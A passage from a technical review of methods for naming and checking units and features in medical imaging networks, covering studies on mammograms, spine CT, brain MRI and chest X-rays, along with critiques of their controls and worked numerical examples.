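To explain a new prediction, DeepMiner finds the eight units that most influenced it and looks up their names. It then shows up to five named units, each with a map of where that unit responded, next to a heat map for the predicted class.

In one case, the network wrongly classified a benign mass as malignant. The most influential unit had the label "calcified vessels", a benign finding, and it responded in the same area that the heat map highlighted. A radiologist who saw this could reasonably doubt the diagnosis. But the unit had contributed to the "malignant" classification, so either its label was incomplete or the network used calcified vessels as evidence of cancer, and a doctor couldn't tell which from the label alone.

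Wu and colleagues also compared the unit names with the radiologists' original descriptions of the images, using a score that averages how similar the words are in meaning, with similarities learned from ordinary text. The mean score was 0.627 for the most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight. These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score for another patient's description. Words with opposite meanings, such as "benign" and "malignant", also tend to count as similar because they appear in similar sentences.

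### Vertebral fractures

In *Interpretable Vertebral Fracture Diagnosis*, Engstler, Keicher and colleagues (2022) applied the expert approach to CT scans of the spine. The group included Khakzar, but unlike the chest X-ray study, it used no annotated concepts. The researchers trained a three-dimensional network to detect fractured vertebrae and set each unit's activation threshold at the usual 0.5%. They then ranked the 512 units by

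c = (number of fractured vertebrae in which the unit is active) / (number of fractured vertebrae),

where a unit counts as active if any position exceeds its threshold.

The researchers call this a correlation with a correct fracture prediction, but the formula leaves out healthy vertebrae. A unit active in 90% of fractured and 90% of healthy vertebrae ranks above one active in 80% of fractured and 5% of healthy ones, although only the second helps find fractures. So the ranking does not exclude units that are active in everyone, like the heart unit in the earlier pneumonia example. Subtracting the share of healthy vertebrae in which the unit is active would solve this.

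Two clinical experts with a combined 22 years of experience in spine imaging examined the ten highest-ranked units. For each unit, they had a collage of 25 fractured vertebrae that strongly activated it and the complete scans of the top five. They found a clinical explanation for seven units. Most of these responded near the endplates, the upper and lower surfaces of a vertebra, where severe fractures cause visible changes. One unit responded to defects in the lower endplate, and another to injury to the middle part of the vertebra, which can press on the spinal cord.

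Engstler and colleagues conclude that the network learned clinically meaningful concepts, and they disregard the three unexplained units as a minority. But those units ranked third, fourth and sixth, so the experts could not explain half of the top six. The experts also saw only fractured vertebrae, so they would see a damaged endplate each time even if a unit responded to every endplate, broken or not.

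A network trained only on a public collection with 254 fractured vertebrae formed no units with recognisable patterns. Recognisable units appeared when added hospital scans brought the number of fractures to 1,246. This fits the suggestion that BrixIA's 4,700 images may be too few for a severity model to form its own detectors.

The researchers also propose a version without names. For a new scan, it shows the most active units, each with the images that activate it most strongly, and the doctor decides what those images have in common. This avoids misnaming units in advance, but it leaves the interpretation to a busy doctor. The researchers did not test this version with doctors.

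### Automatic scoring or expert labels

Automatic scoring covers every unit and is repeatable, since Network Dissection always gives a unit the same name when the images and settings are the same. *CLIP-Dissect* reports that Network Dissection took more than four hours to label the nearly 4,000 units in five layers of a ResNet-50. By comparison, the two experts in the DeepMiner study labelled 60 units.

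Experts can use labels that aren't on a predefined list. Network Dissection could have found "edge of a mass with circumscribed margins" only if somebody had already outlined such edges. Experts can also report that a unit mixes two phenomena, while Network Dissection would give it only the name of the one that scores better.

The expert studies' greatest weakness is that they had no controls. People are good at finding a theme in a set of pictures, and a radiologist who expects signs of disease may well find one. An expert shown only the top images of Zhou and colleagues' rotated "head" detector, a random mixture of units, could easily have named it. Mixing random combinations of units into the survey, without telling the experts which they were, would show how often this happens. If the experts named three quarters of the random combinations too, the 45 named units in DeepMiner would mean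 little.

The two approaches would work better together. Experts could suggest names from the images that activate a unit most strongly, and other experts could then test each name on new images, including many that activate the unit weakly or not at all. The second group should not know how active the unit was on each image, since that would influence their answers.

### The chest X-ray units

Khakzar and colleagues did not report any ratings by radiologists of the units they labelled in 2021, and no other published study is known to include such ratings. Radiologists drew the boxes and outlines, but for other purposes and without seeing the units. Khakzar and colleagues note that DeepMiner's labels came from experts while their own method is automatic, but they don't compare the two on the same network.

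More recent work on chest X-rays has the same gap. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report about 5,000 interpretable patterns in a chest X-ray classifier, selected partly by inspecting the images and comparing the written reports. The patterns did not yet have descriptions, and a planned radiologist review of 100 cases had not taken place.

A proper rating of the 2021 units would be feasible. Oikarinen and colleagues say that specialist labels may need expert raters, so crowd workers may not be enough. For the model with 100 detectors, two radiologists each judging 90 X-rays per detector would give 18,000 yes-or-no answers. At ten seconds per answer, this would take 50 hours in total. The answers would show whether units named "consolidation" respond to consolidation or to any pale patch in the lung.

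## Extensions to other medical networks and to features without drawn masks

Network Dissection requires images with outlined concepts, so researchers studying other medical networks have either chosen tasks that come with outlines or used substitutes, such as radiology reports, models trained on images and text, or masks from another network. Some have also analyzed learned combinations of units instead of individual units.

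### Brain tumour segmentation

Natekar, Kori and Krishnamurthi (2020), in *Demystifying Brain Tumor Segmentation Networks*, also compared individual units with drawn masks, but in networks that outline tumours in MRI scans instead of classifying images. They dissected three such networks, all trained on BraTS 2018, a public collection with outlines of each tumour's parts. The most accurate of the three used DenseNet121 to shrink the image into feature maps, then enlarged the maps to label every pixel.

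Some units in all three networks matched regions such as the whole tumour or the oedema around it. One unit also seemed to trace the brain's white and grey matter. The researchers identified that unit by eye because the dataset has no mask for these tissues.

A match means less here than in a classifier, because these networks were trained to outline tumours. Something close to the output has to resemble the tumour's outline, or the network would fail at its task. Natekar and colleagues reply that a network doesn't need a separate unit for each region, which is true because it could spread the same outline over many units. Rotating a layer would show how much its matches depend on single units. The white and grey matter unit is more interesting because the training labels didn't mark those tissues. But the tissues differ in brightness from their surroundings, so a unit that responds to a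 certain brightness could trace them.

Two choices also make the matches look better. The researchers set the activation threshold at 1% because it gave the best results, both by eye and in overlap with the labelled regions. They then kept only the largest connected region inside the brain. Suppose a unit marks 400 of a tumour's 500 pixels and 300 scattered pixels elsewhere. Removing the scattered pixels raises its IoU from 400/800, or 0.50, to 400/500, or 0.80. This step removes false alarms, which are the main evidence that a unit responds to something other than tumours.

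As with the lung in chest X-rays, the threshold also limits how much a unit can cover. If white and grey matter fill a fifth of an average slice, a unit can cover them completely in at most one slice in 20.

### Phrases from radiology reports

Hospitals already have a written report on nearly every chest X-ray. In *Using Causal Analysis for Conceptual Deep Learning Explanation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used these reports in place of masks. Like Khakzar and colleagues, they used a DenseNet121, but they trained it on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 473,000 chest X-rays and 206,000 reports.

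Their concepts were observations that radiologists often mention, such as a blunt costophrenic angle (the corner of the lung that fluid fills first). A program searched the reports for each concept and recorded whether the radiologist had confirmed it or ruled it out. The researchers then trained a logistic regression to predict each concept from the values of the units in a layer. They added a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The units with nonzero weights are the "concept units" for that concept.

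This selects a group of units for each concept, as Net2Vec does, and one unit can belong to several groups. Units from the third of DenseNet121's four blocks predicted the concepts best. Different "cardiac silhouette" units responded in different parts of the heart and its border, while the "blunt costophrenic angle" units all responded in the lower lungs. The researchers judged these locations by eye because they had no outlines to compare them with.

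A unit that predicts a phrase may still play no part in the diagnosis. To test this, Singla and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through a chosen intermediate step. They trained an image generator to alter an X-ray until the classifier changed its answer. They then gave the concept units their values from one version of the image and all the other units their values from the other version. With invented numbers, the results for one patient might be:

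| Concept units | Other units | Predicted probability of effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | Original image | 0.80 |
| Altered image | Altered image | 0.04 |
| Altered image | Original image | 0.50 |
| Original image | Altered image | 0.20 |

Each effect is the new prediction divided by the original one, minus 1. The total effect is 0.04/0.80 − 1, or −0.95. The indirect effect, which passes through the concept units, is 0.50/0.80 − 1, or −0.38. The direct effect, which bypasses them, is 0.20/0.80 − 1, or −0.75. The direct and indirect effects don't add up to the total because the later layers combine the units nonlinearly.

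The total effects, presumably given without their minus signs, were 0.97 for cardiomegaly, 0.96 for oedema and 0.89 for pleural effusion, so the altered images changed the classifier's answers. Singla and colleagues ranked the concepts for each diagnosis by their indirect effects, and the top concepts matched what clinicians look for. Randomly chosen units, used as a control, had a small indirect effect, which supports the claim that the selected units matter to the diagnosis.

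Showing that a unit predicts a phrase in radiology reports and affects the diagnosis is weaker evidence that the unit is named correctly. A radiologist who sees an effusion will often mention a blunt costophrenic angle in the same report, so a unit that responds to any sign of effusion will predict that phrase well. Changing the unit will also change the diagnosis. The unit would therefore pass both tests even if it ignored the costophrenic angle. Comparing its active region with an outline of the angle could reveal the mistake.

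Mediation can also be part of training. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a training objective that shapes each concept's causal effect on the output, so that the concepts a network activates are those that cause its answer. This might make a new X-ray model easier to explain, but it can't explain a model that a hospital already uses.

### Concept directions and steering

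Singla and colleagues compared their ranking of concepts with one from TCAV, an earlier method that represents a concept as a direction in a layer instead of a set of units. For each diagnosis, both methods ranked the same ten concepts highest, in a slightly different order, so the causal test did little to change which concepts looked important.

A direction is a list of numbers, one for each unit in a layer. To find the direction for "chest tube", TCAV needs example images with chest tubes and a set of random images. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their unit values, and the direction is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. It then measures how much a prediction changes when the layer's values move a little in that direction.

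Suppose a layer has two units and the direction for "chest tube" is (0.8, 0.6). If the atelectasis score rises by 1.0 when the first unit's activity increases by 1, and falls by 0.5 when the second's does, its sensitivity to the concept is 0.8 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.5. Rotating the layer would rotate the direction and the score's rates of change together, leaving this result unchanged. Measuring sensitivity along a direction therefore doesn't require assuming that single units are special, which is the assumption the rotation experiment was designed to test.

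*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) removes the need for example images. It uses an image-text model, which represents pictures and sentences as comparable lists of numbers, and trains a linear layer to convert these lists into those of the network under study. The layer can then turn any sentence into a direction. If the rest of the network is linear, its sensitivity to the sentence can be calculated without any images.

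They tested this on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise four findings and "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, using 5,000 random sentences from the reports as concepts. Some of the highest-ranked sentences made sense, such as "increasing atelectasis", but others had no clear link to the diagnosis, such as one about a fractured wire in the breastbone.

Nicolson and colleagues tested whether the method could reveal a shortcut by training a second model on data that contained one. They removed every patient who had atelectasis but no support device, so the disease always appeared with a device. Of the 50 sentences that most increased this second model's score for atelectasis, 44 were about support devices, compared with 13 for the standard model.

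This test is more useful than asking whether an explanation looks plausible, because the researchers knew what the training encouraged the model to learn. It also needed no masks of the devices. But the researchers had a standard model for comparison, while a hospital usually has only the model it wants to check. Without a comparison, the hospital could read 13 device sentences out of 50 as a warning sign or as the normal result of treating sick patients with tubes.

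Nicolson and colleagues note that an unexpected sentence can come from real sensitivity to the concept, errors in converting between the two models, or noise in the gradients. A sentence doesn't identify a location in the image, so a doctor can't tell which cause applies by checking whether the model responded to the tube. *Explaining Chest X-Ray Pathology Models Using Textual Concepts* also uses an existing image-text model to explain X-ray classifiers without annotated concepts, so it too depends on how well that model represents radiology concepts.

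Researchers can also use a direction to change what a network does. In activation steering, they add a multiple of the direction to a layer's values and observe the output. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, lists steering among the interventions that interpretable directions make possible, but warns that interpretations are hard to validate.

In the example above, adding twice the "chest tube" direction raises the atelectasis score by 1.0. If the layer is the last one, this follows from the weights, so steering gives no new evidence about what the direction represents. Steering is a better test in an earlier layer, particularly in a model that writes reports. Steering such a model towards "chest tube" should make it mention a tube and leave the rest of the report much the same. If it also starts to report a pneumothorax, the direction probably mixes chest tubes with pneumothorax.

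### Rules that experts can edit

Ngan and colleagues still used single units and overlap, but let doctors choose which units an explanation may use. They trained VGG-16 on 400 CheXpert images to distinguish pleural effusion from healthy lungs. For each image, they recorded a unit as "on" if its total activity exceeded its average over the training images. They then fitted a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from which units are on. One of its rules is that the patient has an effusion if two particular units are both off.

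To name the units, they trained a separate model to draw boxes around nine regions, such as the heart and the collarbones. A unit received a region's name if its active area overlapped the region's box with an IoU above 0.5 in more than 70% of the images. The usual IoU cut-off is 0.04, so this test was far stricter, and only 19% of the 512 units passed. The names refer to places, so a "cardiac silhouette" unit could respond to the heart itself or to fluid that hides its edge.

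The first set of rules used five units, three of which a medical expert judged irrelevant. One of the three had no name, and the other two were "right clavicle" units, although the clavicle is at the top of the chest and an effusion usually collects at the bottom. The researchers replaced all three with units for the left and right hilum, where vessels and airways enter the lungs. Sensitivity stayed at 93.0% and specificity rose from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the rules' agreement with the network fell from 98.2% to 97.0%.

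These figures probably describe the training set, which was used to build the rules. The validation set had 40 patients with effusion, and 93.0% of 40 is 37.2, which isn't a possible count. The training set had 200, and 93.0% of 200 is exactly 186.

The new rules are easier for a doctor to accept, but the network hasn't changed. Ngan and colleagues mention that the collarbones may indicate how the patient was positioned, which could be a shortcut if sicker patients are X-rayed in a different position. Deleting the collarbone units from the rules would then hide the shortcut from the doctor while the network kept using it.

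The researchers also switched off groups of units in the network itself, which is more informative:

| Units left on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 96.2% |
| The 19% with an anatomical name | 94.3% |
| The 81% without a name | 93.0% |
| Random unnamed units, up to the number of named ones | Up to about 78% |

The named units are more useful than the same number of unnamed ones, but the unnamed units together do almost as well without them. An explanation that uses only named units can therefore match the network's answers and still leave out most of the ways the network could reach them.

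The final rules also omit the costophrenic angles, where a small effusion shows first. With only the units for these angles and the collarbones left on, accuracy was 54.8%, close to chance. The network may not use the angles because most of its training examples were large effusions. Or it may have units for them that never reached an IoU of 0.5, because the boxes are small and the feature maps are coarse.

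### Matching units to words

Image-text models can also name units directly. *CLIP-Dissect* does this in three steps:

1. An image-text model compares every probe image with every word on a list and gives each pair a similarity score.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the method records each unit's average activity in each image.
3. For each unit, the method picks the word whose similarity scores best match the unit's activity across the images.

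The default way of matching looks at the images that activate the unit most strongly. It favours words that fit these images well but don't fit most other images. In simplified form, the score is

log p(word given the unit's top images) − λ × log p(word in general),

where λ sets how strongly the method penalises common words. With λ = 1, a word with a probability of 0.6 for the top images and 0.1 in general scores log(0.6/0.1), or 1.79. A word with a probability of 0.9 for both scores 0. "Calcification" can therefore beat "breast" as a name for a unit in a mammography network, even though every one of the images shows a breast.

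Adding a concept requires only typing a word, and the method can name a unit for something that nobody can outline, such as dense tissue throughout the breast. But it averages each feature map into a single number, so it can't distinguish a unit that responds to a tumour from one that responds to a marker next to it. The accuracy of the names is also limited by the image-text model, and most such models were trained on few medical images.

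In *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues (2025) therefore used a model trained on mammograms and their reports. With two radiologists, they compiled a list of 763 concepts, of which 369 relate to mammography and 394 are everyday words for materials, colours, objects and nature. The radiologists only had to help write this list, whereas experts in the earlier mammography studies had to name each unit by hand.

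In one study, a network trained on mammograms captured many more mammography concepts than one trained on ImageNet, but the main comparison used a different image-text model to help name each network's units. The ImageNet network may have scored poorly because it had learned little about mammograms, or because the model used to name its units was poor at identifying mammography concepts. Using the same image-text model for both networks would distinguish between these explanations.

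The everyday words can serve as a control, although the researchers don't present them as one. The mammography network captured 240 of the 369 mammography concepts (65%) and 58 of the 394 everyday ones (15%). A few of the everyday words, such as a colour, may fairly describe a mammogram. The others give a rough idea of how often the method finds a concept that isn't there.

Salahuddin and colleagues then fine-tuned the network for specific tasks and dissected it again. The version trained to detect suspicious calcifications reached an AUC of 0.975 and captured seven terms for the shape of calcifications that the original network had not captured. Most of these terms, such as "eggshell calcification", describe harmless deposits. This version also lost three terms, including "amorphous calcification", which can be a sign of cancer. The version trained to rate breast density captured slightly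 fewer density concepts than the original network.

The researchers interpret this as a trade-off between specialising and keeping a broad range of concepts. A network that is good at finding suspicious calcifications may well need to recognise harmless ones in order to rule them out. The loss of a suspicious type is harder to explain, but it may be due to how the concepts are named, because the researchers suspect that some matches depend on a single keyword. One unit's top five concepts all contained "calcification", but a radiologist could confirm only three of them in the unit's top images. One of the other two was "stable calcification", which nobody can identify from a single image because it means the deposit hasn't changed over time.

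Another unit matched several phrases about breast implants, and four of its five top images showed an implant. But half of the 84 probe images showed implants, so five picked at random would include at least four such images about 18% of the time. The unit may detect implants, but those five images are weak evidence that it does, especially since the researchers chose the unit as an example.

### Masks drawn on request

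A method can locate concepts in images without drawn masks. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, used a segmentation model that accepts any list of words and marks where each appears in an image. They then searched for the logical formula of concepts with the highest IoU, as in earlier work on compositional explanations.

For a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, formulas from the model's masks scored about as well as those from human masks. In the highest of five ranges of activity, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human ones, but only 56% of the concepts were the same. Some of the differences were harmless, such as "CD player" and "video player" for similar objects.

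The advantage was larger for a network trained to recognise bird species, which had no suitable masks drawn by people. Using annotated scenes instead gave units in a bird classifier names such as "pool table". In a study with 100 participants, names from the new method averaged 4.30 out of 5 for relevance to the task, and names based on scenes averaged 1.51.

A higher IoU doesn't prove that a name is better, because this method compares units with masks it generates itself. If the segmentation model and the network both mistake one thing for another, the unit's activations and the mask will still overlap closely. La Rosa and Gilpin also let users add missing words and repeat the search, and the score for a "shop" unit rose after such an addition. As with longer formulas, a wider choice of words can raise the score by chance.

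They did not test the method on medical images. For chest X-rays, it would need a model that can mark consolidation on request, and even radiologists disagree about where consolidation ends. The method is more promising for anatomy and equipment. With a model that could mark tubes, wires and metal letters, researchers could name many of the units that current probe datasets leave out, and a radiologist could check a sample of the model's masks much faster than they could draw them all.

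### Comparing an image with its lookalikes

Methods that use only a unit's strongest images have trouble distinguishing things that usually appear together. If a unit responds to spider webs, most of its top images will also contain a spider. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by pairing each top image with a similar image that activates the unit less than average. If the paired images showed insects without a web, that would suggest the unit responds to the web.

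They used these pairs in two ways. First, they showed both groups of images to a model that can describe pictures and asked what appeared only in the first group. Second, they changed how an image-text model chooses among the suggested names. Each image is a list of numbers with length 1, p for a top image and n for its lookalike. The method computes

v = p − γ (p · n) n,

where p · n is the similarity between the two images and γ sets how much of their shared content to remove. It then chooses the name most similar to the average of v over the pairs, with more weight on the images that activate the unit most.

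On everyday photographs, this produced names that activated the units more strongly than names from other methods did. The researchers also tried it on 64 features of a skin-lesion model, using a public dataset of about 25,000 images. Removing all the shared content (γ = 1) worked less well there than removing half of it.

This is because skin lesions look very similar. The average similarity between the top images and their lookalikes was 0.96. At that similarity, γ = 1 removes most of the image's description, leaving v with a length of only 0.28, while γ = 0.5 leaves a length of 0.56. Chest X-rays also look very similar to one another, so the same problem would probably arise.

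With γ = 0.5 and names suggested from the pairs, the average correlation between a feature's activity and the presence of the named concept was 0.253. *CLIP-Dissect* reached 0.229 with the same list of names. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so 64 features are too few to establish which method is better. Another image-text model estimated whether the concept was present, so a mistake common to such models could raise the score of a wrong name.

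For chest X-rays, lookalike images could also help catch the false alarms that the X-ray version of Network Dissection ignores. The lookalikes in this study can't reveal false alarms, because the researchers chose images that activate the unit only weakly. But a researcher could search in the same way for X-rays that resemble the consolidation images and activate the unit but show no consolidation.

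### Sparse autoencoders

All these methods name something in a network, and a unit may be a poor choice if it responds to several unrelated things. One explanation for such units is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with the others. This can work if only a few concepts appear in any one image. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to recover those directions.

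It takes a layer's values, x, and calculates a much longer list of feature activities, h. From these, it tries to rebuild the original values:

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights, and each column of W₂ is the direction for one feature. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ hᵢ.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises feature activity so that few features are active at once. The basic version fixes the length of the directions, because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the activities and lengthen the directions to compensate.

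Suppose a layer has two units but represents three features: consolidation as (1, 0), effusion as (0, 1) and a chest tube as (0.71, 0.71). An X-ray that shows only a tube gives the values (2.1, 2.1). The autoencoder could reconstruct these values from 2.1 of the consolidation feature and 2.1 of the effusion feature, a total activity of 4.2, or from 3.0 of the tube feature alone. The penalty on total activity favours using the tube feature. Examining units one at a time would miss the tube feature, because the first unit would look like a consolidation unit that sometimes responds to tubes.

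The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate every active feature. For example, if a feature's true activity is 3.0 and λ is 1, the total is lowest when the autoencoder outputs 2.5. A "gated" autoencoder avoids this by computing separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and applying the penalty only to the first computation.

In *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024) trained a variant of this design on a chest X-ray model. They report that it rebuilt the model's values more accurately than an earlier design, with fewer active features per image. To name a feature, they collected the radiology reports for the images that activated it most and asked a language model to describe what the reports had in common. For a new X-ray, another language model turned the descriptions of the active features into a full report.

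On MIMIC-CXR, the generated reports were competitive with those of leading systems on measures designed for radiology, and the system needed much less computing power to train. Taken together, the feature descriptions must therefore contain useful information. But a good report doesn't show that each name is correct, because several features can support the same sentence and a wrong name may have little effect. The language model that named the features also had access only to reports. If most patients with a chest tube have a pneumothorax, the reports will mention both, and without the images the model can't determine which one the feature responds to.

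Tang and colleagues looked for features in a chest X-ray classifier rather than a general image model so that the features would relate to the classifier's diagnoses. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the values at one point in a network from those at another. They trained 100 transcoders, each with 15,000 features, at most 32 of which could be active at once, and then reduced the 1.5 million candidates to about 5,000 patterns.

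About 400 of these patterns concern medical devices and 500 concern image artefacts, which Covid-CXR can hardly cover. But the researchers gave priority to patterns that fit the diagnoses and the anatomy, so the collection may look more medical than the classifier is, because a pattern that seems irrelevant could be a shortcut the classifier depends on.

A more basic problem is that the transcoders received the text of the radiology report along with the image, while the classifier received only the image. A pattern for "pleural effusion" could therefore become active because the radiologist had written those words. Such a pattern would seem to match the images perfectly without showing that the classifier had detected anything in them. Retraining the transcoders without the text would show how many patterns come from the image.

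A weighted sum of 20 to 50 patterns then replaces the classifier for each diagnosis. Tang and colleagues call the weighted sum's accuracy competitive, but the figure they give, 0.88, is for the original classifier. Even that figure is hard to judge, since accuracy means little for rare findings. It matters more how often the two classifiers give the same answer for the same patient, because if they often disagree, the patterns explain the new classifier and not the one Tang and colleagues set out to interpret.

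Both studies worked with one list of numbers for the whole image, so their features have no location. A researcher could avoid this in DenseNet121 by training an autoencoder on the 1,024 values in each cell of the final 7-by-7 grid. Every feature would then have its own feature map, and the researcher could use the existing boxes and outlines to test whether a learned "consolidation" feature overlaps with consolidation better than the best single unit does.
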